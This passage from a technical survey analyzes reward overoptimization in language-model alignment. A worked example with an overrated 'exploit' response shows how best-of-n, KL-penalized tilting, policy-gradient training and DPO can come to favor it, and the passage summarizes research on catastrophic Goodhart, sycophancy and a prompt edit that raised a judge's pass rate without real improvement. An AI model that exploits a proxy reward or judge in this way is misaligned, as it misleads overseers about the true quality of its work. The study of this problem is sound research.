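χPO is the cheapest to run, since it costs about as much as DPO in training and nothing extra afterward. PEPO saves memory by sharing one language model, but it doesn't produce a single trained model that developers could train further. Reward ensembles add cost whenever the system scores a response. For PPO, this cost ends with training, while best-of-n pays it for every answer.

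Only the reward ensemble has been tested on two methods with the same policy and gold model. Results for the other remedies suggest that overrated, poorly covered responses are a problem for both best-of-n and DPO, but they don't show that the two methods select the same ones. A novelty penalty that works in best-of-n may also fail in PPO. Best-of-n applies the penalty once, to samples from a fixed policy, while PPO would train against the penalized score, so the policy could also learn to exploit errors in the novelty estimate.

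## One scoring error under each method: a worked example

Nobody could list all of a proxy's errors in the experiments, so a made-up example with one known error makes it easier to see how each method reacts. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each of which could also stand for a group of similar responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
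| Plain | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The proxy scores the first two correctly and overrates the exploit by 5 points. This error is hard to detect in samples from the reference policy, where the proxy reward averages 0.103 and the gold reward averages 0.098.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n returns the exploit if it appears even once among the n samples, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. It returns a plain response only if all n samples are plain, which has probability 0.899^n. In all other cases it returns a good response. The expected gold reward is therefore

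3(0.999^n) − 0.899^n − 2

| n | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 1.0% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 34 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 2.26 | −0.90 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 34 and becomes negative above about n = 405. It rises at first because a good response appears about once in 10 samples and the exploit only about once in 1,000.

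### Exponential tilting

Tilting multiplies each probability by exp(proxy reward / τ) and rescales. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the exploit's proxy reward lowered from 3 to 1.1.

| τ | Good | Exploit | Gold reward, exploit scored 3 | Gold reward, exploit scored 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.4% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 19.8% | −0.03 | 0.44 |
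| 0.1 | 0.0% | 100.0% | −2.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 100.0% / 59.7% | −2.00 | −0.79 |

(In the last row, the exploit's share is 100.0% when it scores 3 and 59.7% when it scores 1.1.)

With the original scores, the gold reward peaks at about 0.20. At that peak, the exploit makes up 3.3% of responses, the same as in best-of-34, but good responses make up only 27%. A penalty weak enough to make good responses common also lets the exploit dominate.

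Tilting looks no better against best-of-n at equal KL. Best-of-34 is 2.1 nats from the reference policy. At that distance, tilting has a higher proxy reward than best-of-34 (1.39 against 1.04), but the exploit makes up 35% of its outputs and its gold reward is −0.35.

Lowering the exploit's score to 1.1 does not change which responses best-of-n returns, because the exploit still ranks first. But it greatly changes the results of tilting, which now peaks near τ = 0.14 at 0.93, a higher gold reward than best-of-n ever reaches. The gold reward under tilting still falls eventually, because the exploit still has the highest score.

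Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while tilting also uses their size. Under tilting, two responses are equally common when the rarer one's lead in proxy reward equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. The exploit leads the good response by 2 and is 100 times rarer, so the two are equally common at τ = 2/log 100, or 0.43. If the exploit were 1,000 times rarer, τ would only have to fall to 0.29 for them to be equally common, but best-of-n would need ten times as many samples, about 6,900 instead of 690.

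The two methods behave much alike when scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier comparison. They differ here because one rare response has an unusually large score.

### Rank and score size in general

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived formulas that express this difference for any behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under tilting, the change in how often a behavior occurs is

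Cov( behavior, exp(r/τ) ) / Z

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. For best-of-n without ties, it is

n · Cov( behavior, u^(n−1) )

where u is the response's percentile by proxy reward.

When τ is large, the first formula depends almost entirely on the covariance with the reward itself, so average scores determine the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues point out that as τ shrinks, rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse that direction. In the example, the covariance between proxy and gold reward is 0.084 under the reference policy, so a little tilting helps. Below τ of about 0.30, the exploit has so much probability that good responses are rarer than before optimization.

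A policy trained to imitate best-of-n should, like best-of-n itself, depend on the order of the scores and not their size. Amini and colleagues note that their training objective stays the same under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order.

One could also convert the scores to percentiles before tilting. If each response in the example gets the midpoint of its percentile range, the exploit's lead over the good response shrinks to about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best gold reward under tilting rises from 0.20 to 0.93. The exploit still ranks first, so enough optimization would favor it.

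### Policy-gradient training

Tilting describes where KL-penalized reinforcement learning should end, but training takes its own path. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each response, the number that a softmax converts into a probability. Without a KL penalty, the expected push on a logit in each update is proportional to

π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

At the start, the average proxy reward is 0.103, which gives:

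- Plain: 0.899 × (−0.103) = −0.093
- Good: 0.1 × 0.897 = 0.090
- Exploit: 0.001 × 2.897 = 0.003

The push on the good response is about 31 times the push on the exploit, so the exploit's odds against the good response initially fall. Under tilting, every reduction in τ raises those odds.

The good response scores above average only while plain responses are more than twice as common as the exploit. Once good responses dominate, training reinforces only the exploit. If the policy is 99.9% good and 0.1% exploit, the push on the exploit is only 0.002, but it grows with the exploit's share and reaches 0.18 when that share is 10%.

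If the policy follows these expected updates in very small steps, it reaches 99% good responses while the exploit is still below 0.1%. The gold reward is then about 0.99, and the exploit takes over only much later. Stopping early therefore works far better here than a KL penalty, whose optimum never has a gold reward above 0.20. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, early stopping and a KL penalty gave about the same gold reward, so the objective alone does not explain that result.

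Real training is noisier. A batch of 256 responses from the reference policy has a 77% chance of containing no exploit, in which case it gives no direct signal about the exploit's score. A batch that contains the exploit once pushes the exploit's logit about four times as hard as the average update would.

A language model also has no separate logit for each response. If good answers are longer than plain ones and the exploit is longer still, an update that favors length can raise the probability of both the good answers and the exploit. The exploit can then become more common before training has sampled it.

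### DPO and the missing comparison

DPO doesn't query the proxy during training, so its result depends on whether the exploit appears in the stored comparisons and whether the proxy or raters labeled them. If the proxy supplied the labels, its error would enter the data, and with unlimited comparisons DPO's ideal solution would be the tilted policy above. If raters correctly marked the exploit as worse, lowering the exploit's probability would reduce DPO's loss.

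If a developer draws 300 pairs from the reference policy, there is a 55% chance that none of the 600 responses is the exploit. Suppose none is, and the labels follow the gold rewards exactly. At τ = 0.5, DPO's loss is then lowest when the odds of a good response against a plain one are 0.82 to 1. A policy with these odds could produce the exploit 0.1% of the time, for an average gold reward of 0.45, or 50% of the time, for an average of −0.77. As in the null-space argument, the loss is the same for both, so the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

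*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) analyzes a similar case with three responses and one comparison. In its synthetic test, DPO gave some responses outside the data a higher probability than the reference model did, while PPO gave them a low probability and found the best policy. But with the proxy in this section's example, PPO would eventually favor the exploit.

There is some evidence that language models also move probability away from the stored responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declined during training. The paper infers that this probability moves to responses unlike the training data. The measurement cannot show whether it moves there or to close rewordings of the stored responses, although the paper argues that similar responses probably lose probability too.

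Adding comparisons that include the exploit may not be enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO lowers the true reward even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy in this case cannot represent the ideal solution, so DPO compromises between pairs. Depending on how often each pair appears, the policy can improve, get worse or stay the same.

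The exploit's rarity also makes the proxy hard to repair. To have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, a developer would have to label about 3,000 responses from the reference policy, but only 14 from the policy tilted at τ = 0.5. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) build a labeling method on this idea in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They sample responses to label from a policy that is optimized against the current proxy and shifted toward its less likely responses, then correct the proxy before the final optimization.

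Dandapanthula and colleagues' theoretical model has one good response and many rare bad ones that the proxy overrates. If each label corrects only the response it belongs to, sampling from the reference policy requires roughly 1/p times as many labels, where p is the total probability of the bad responses. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, they found that correcting the proxy with their samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples left the hacking in place.

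### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the example, a large enough τ keeps the exploit rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail to provide even this protection if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential.

Their proof moves a small amount of probability to responses with extreme scores. Suppose a policy gives a total probability of 10/t to all responses that score above t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever the value of t. The table shows the resulting KL divergence when the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability t^(−3), and when they have an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t).

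| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no KL divergence from the reference policy once t is large. A policy can have an enormous proxy reward while behaving like the reference policy nearly all the time, and its gold reward need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A bounded proxy reward rules them out.

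If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises the gold reward without limit. They found the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors when they kept only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent, the average gold reward returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. This covers the case of rare, very large noise that Gao and colleagues' proof left out.

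Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

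These results suggest that heavy tails did not cause the overoptimization seen in practice, but they do not rule out heavy tails. A sample of 16,000 texts will usually miss an exploit that occurs once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also do not guarantee light-tailed errors.

Overoptimization does not require a heavy tail either. All the scores in the worked example lie between 0 and 3, yet the gold reward becomes negative because the error falls on the worst response. Kwa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Gao and colleagues' results, that the proxy's errors depend on quality. They also show that overoptimization can occur even when the error averages zero at every level of quality.

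### A test that changes only the scores

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising the magnitude of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking, so best-of-n would choose the same responses.

They used the transformed scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. They attribute the collapse to occasional extreme scores, which can dominate a policy-gradient update. The experiment confirms that score size matters in training even when the ranking stays the same. But the transformation also shrinks scores that lie between −1 and 1, which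 changes the strength of the penalty for ordinary responses, so the extreme scores may not account for the whole effect.

Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, made training more stable. The Rényi divergence of order 2 gives the same form of policy as the chi-squared penalty. In the worked example, the best policy of that form produces 97% good responses and 3% exploits. Its gold reward is 0.91, compared with 0.20 under the KL penalty.

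Zhang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. Their proof bounds how fast the proxy reward can grow with n, but the gold reward can still fall, as the worked example shows.

### Why distance cannot rank the methods

If larger changes to a policy always exposed larger errors, one could rank methods by how far they move it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an unreviewed framework paper by Vansh Wahi, examines this idea for changes to a model's weights, selection among its outputs and edits to its prompt. It offers an upper bound. If the proxy's error varies by at most M across responses, the average error can change by at most

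M · √(KL/2)

In the worked example, M is 5. Tilting at τ = 0.8 moves the policy 0.21 nats from the reference policy. At that distance, the bound on the growth in average error is 1.6, and the actual growth is 0.16. Best-of-34 is ten times as far from the reference policy but has nearly the same average error, because the exploit's share is 3.3% under both methods.

A policy farther from the initial one can be less exposed to a scoring error. In the paper's counterexample, the initial policy gives three responses equal probability, and the proxy overrates only the second. A policy with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the initial policy but produces the overrated response less than half as often. A policy with probabilities of 33%, 40% and 27% has a divergence of only 0.013 nats but produces that response more often than the initial policy does.

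A second example in the paper has five responses with an average true reward of 0.31 under the base policy. The paper uses tilting to represent flexible changes to the model's weights and a more restricted reweighting to represent prompt edits. It applies each method to two faulty proxies.

| Proxy's main error | Tilting | Best-of-n | Restricted reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare, poor responses | Peaks at 0.67, falls to 0.40 | Peaks at 0.68, falls toward 0.10 | Ends at 0.60 |
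| Overrates a common, poor response | Declines from the start | Declines from the start | Ends at 0.04 |

The restricted method avoids the rare errors because it cannot concentrate probability on them, but this limit doesn't help when the overrated response is already common. With the first proxy, tilting and best-of-n have similar peaks, unlike in the three-response example. This is consistent with tilting depending on score size and best-of-n only on rank, since this proxy scores the poor responses only slightly above the best one.

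The calculation uses no language model, and real prompt edits may not act like the restricted reweighting. The paper cites a production case in which a prompt edit raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of reported defects that were real did not change. Limiting the length of prompt edits would not reliably prevent this, because a short instruction can substantially change a model's behavior.
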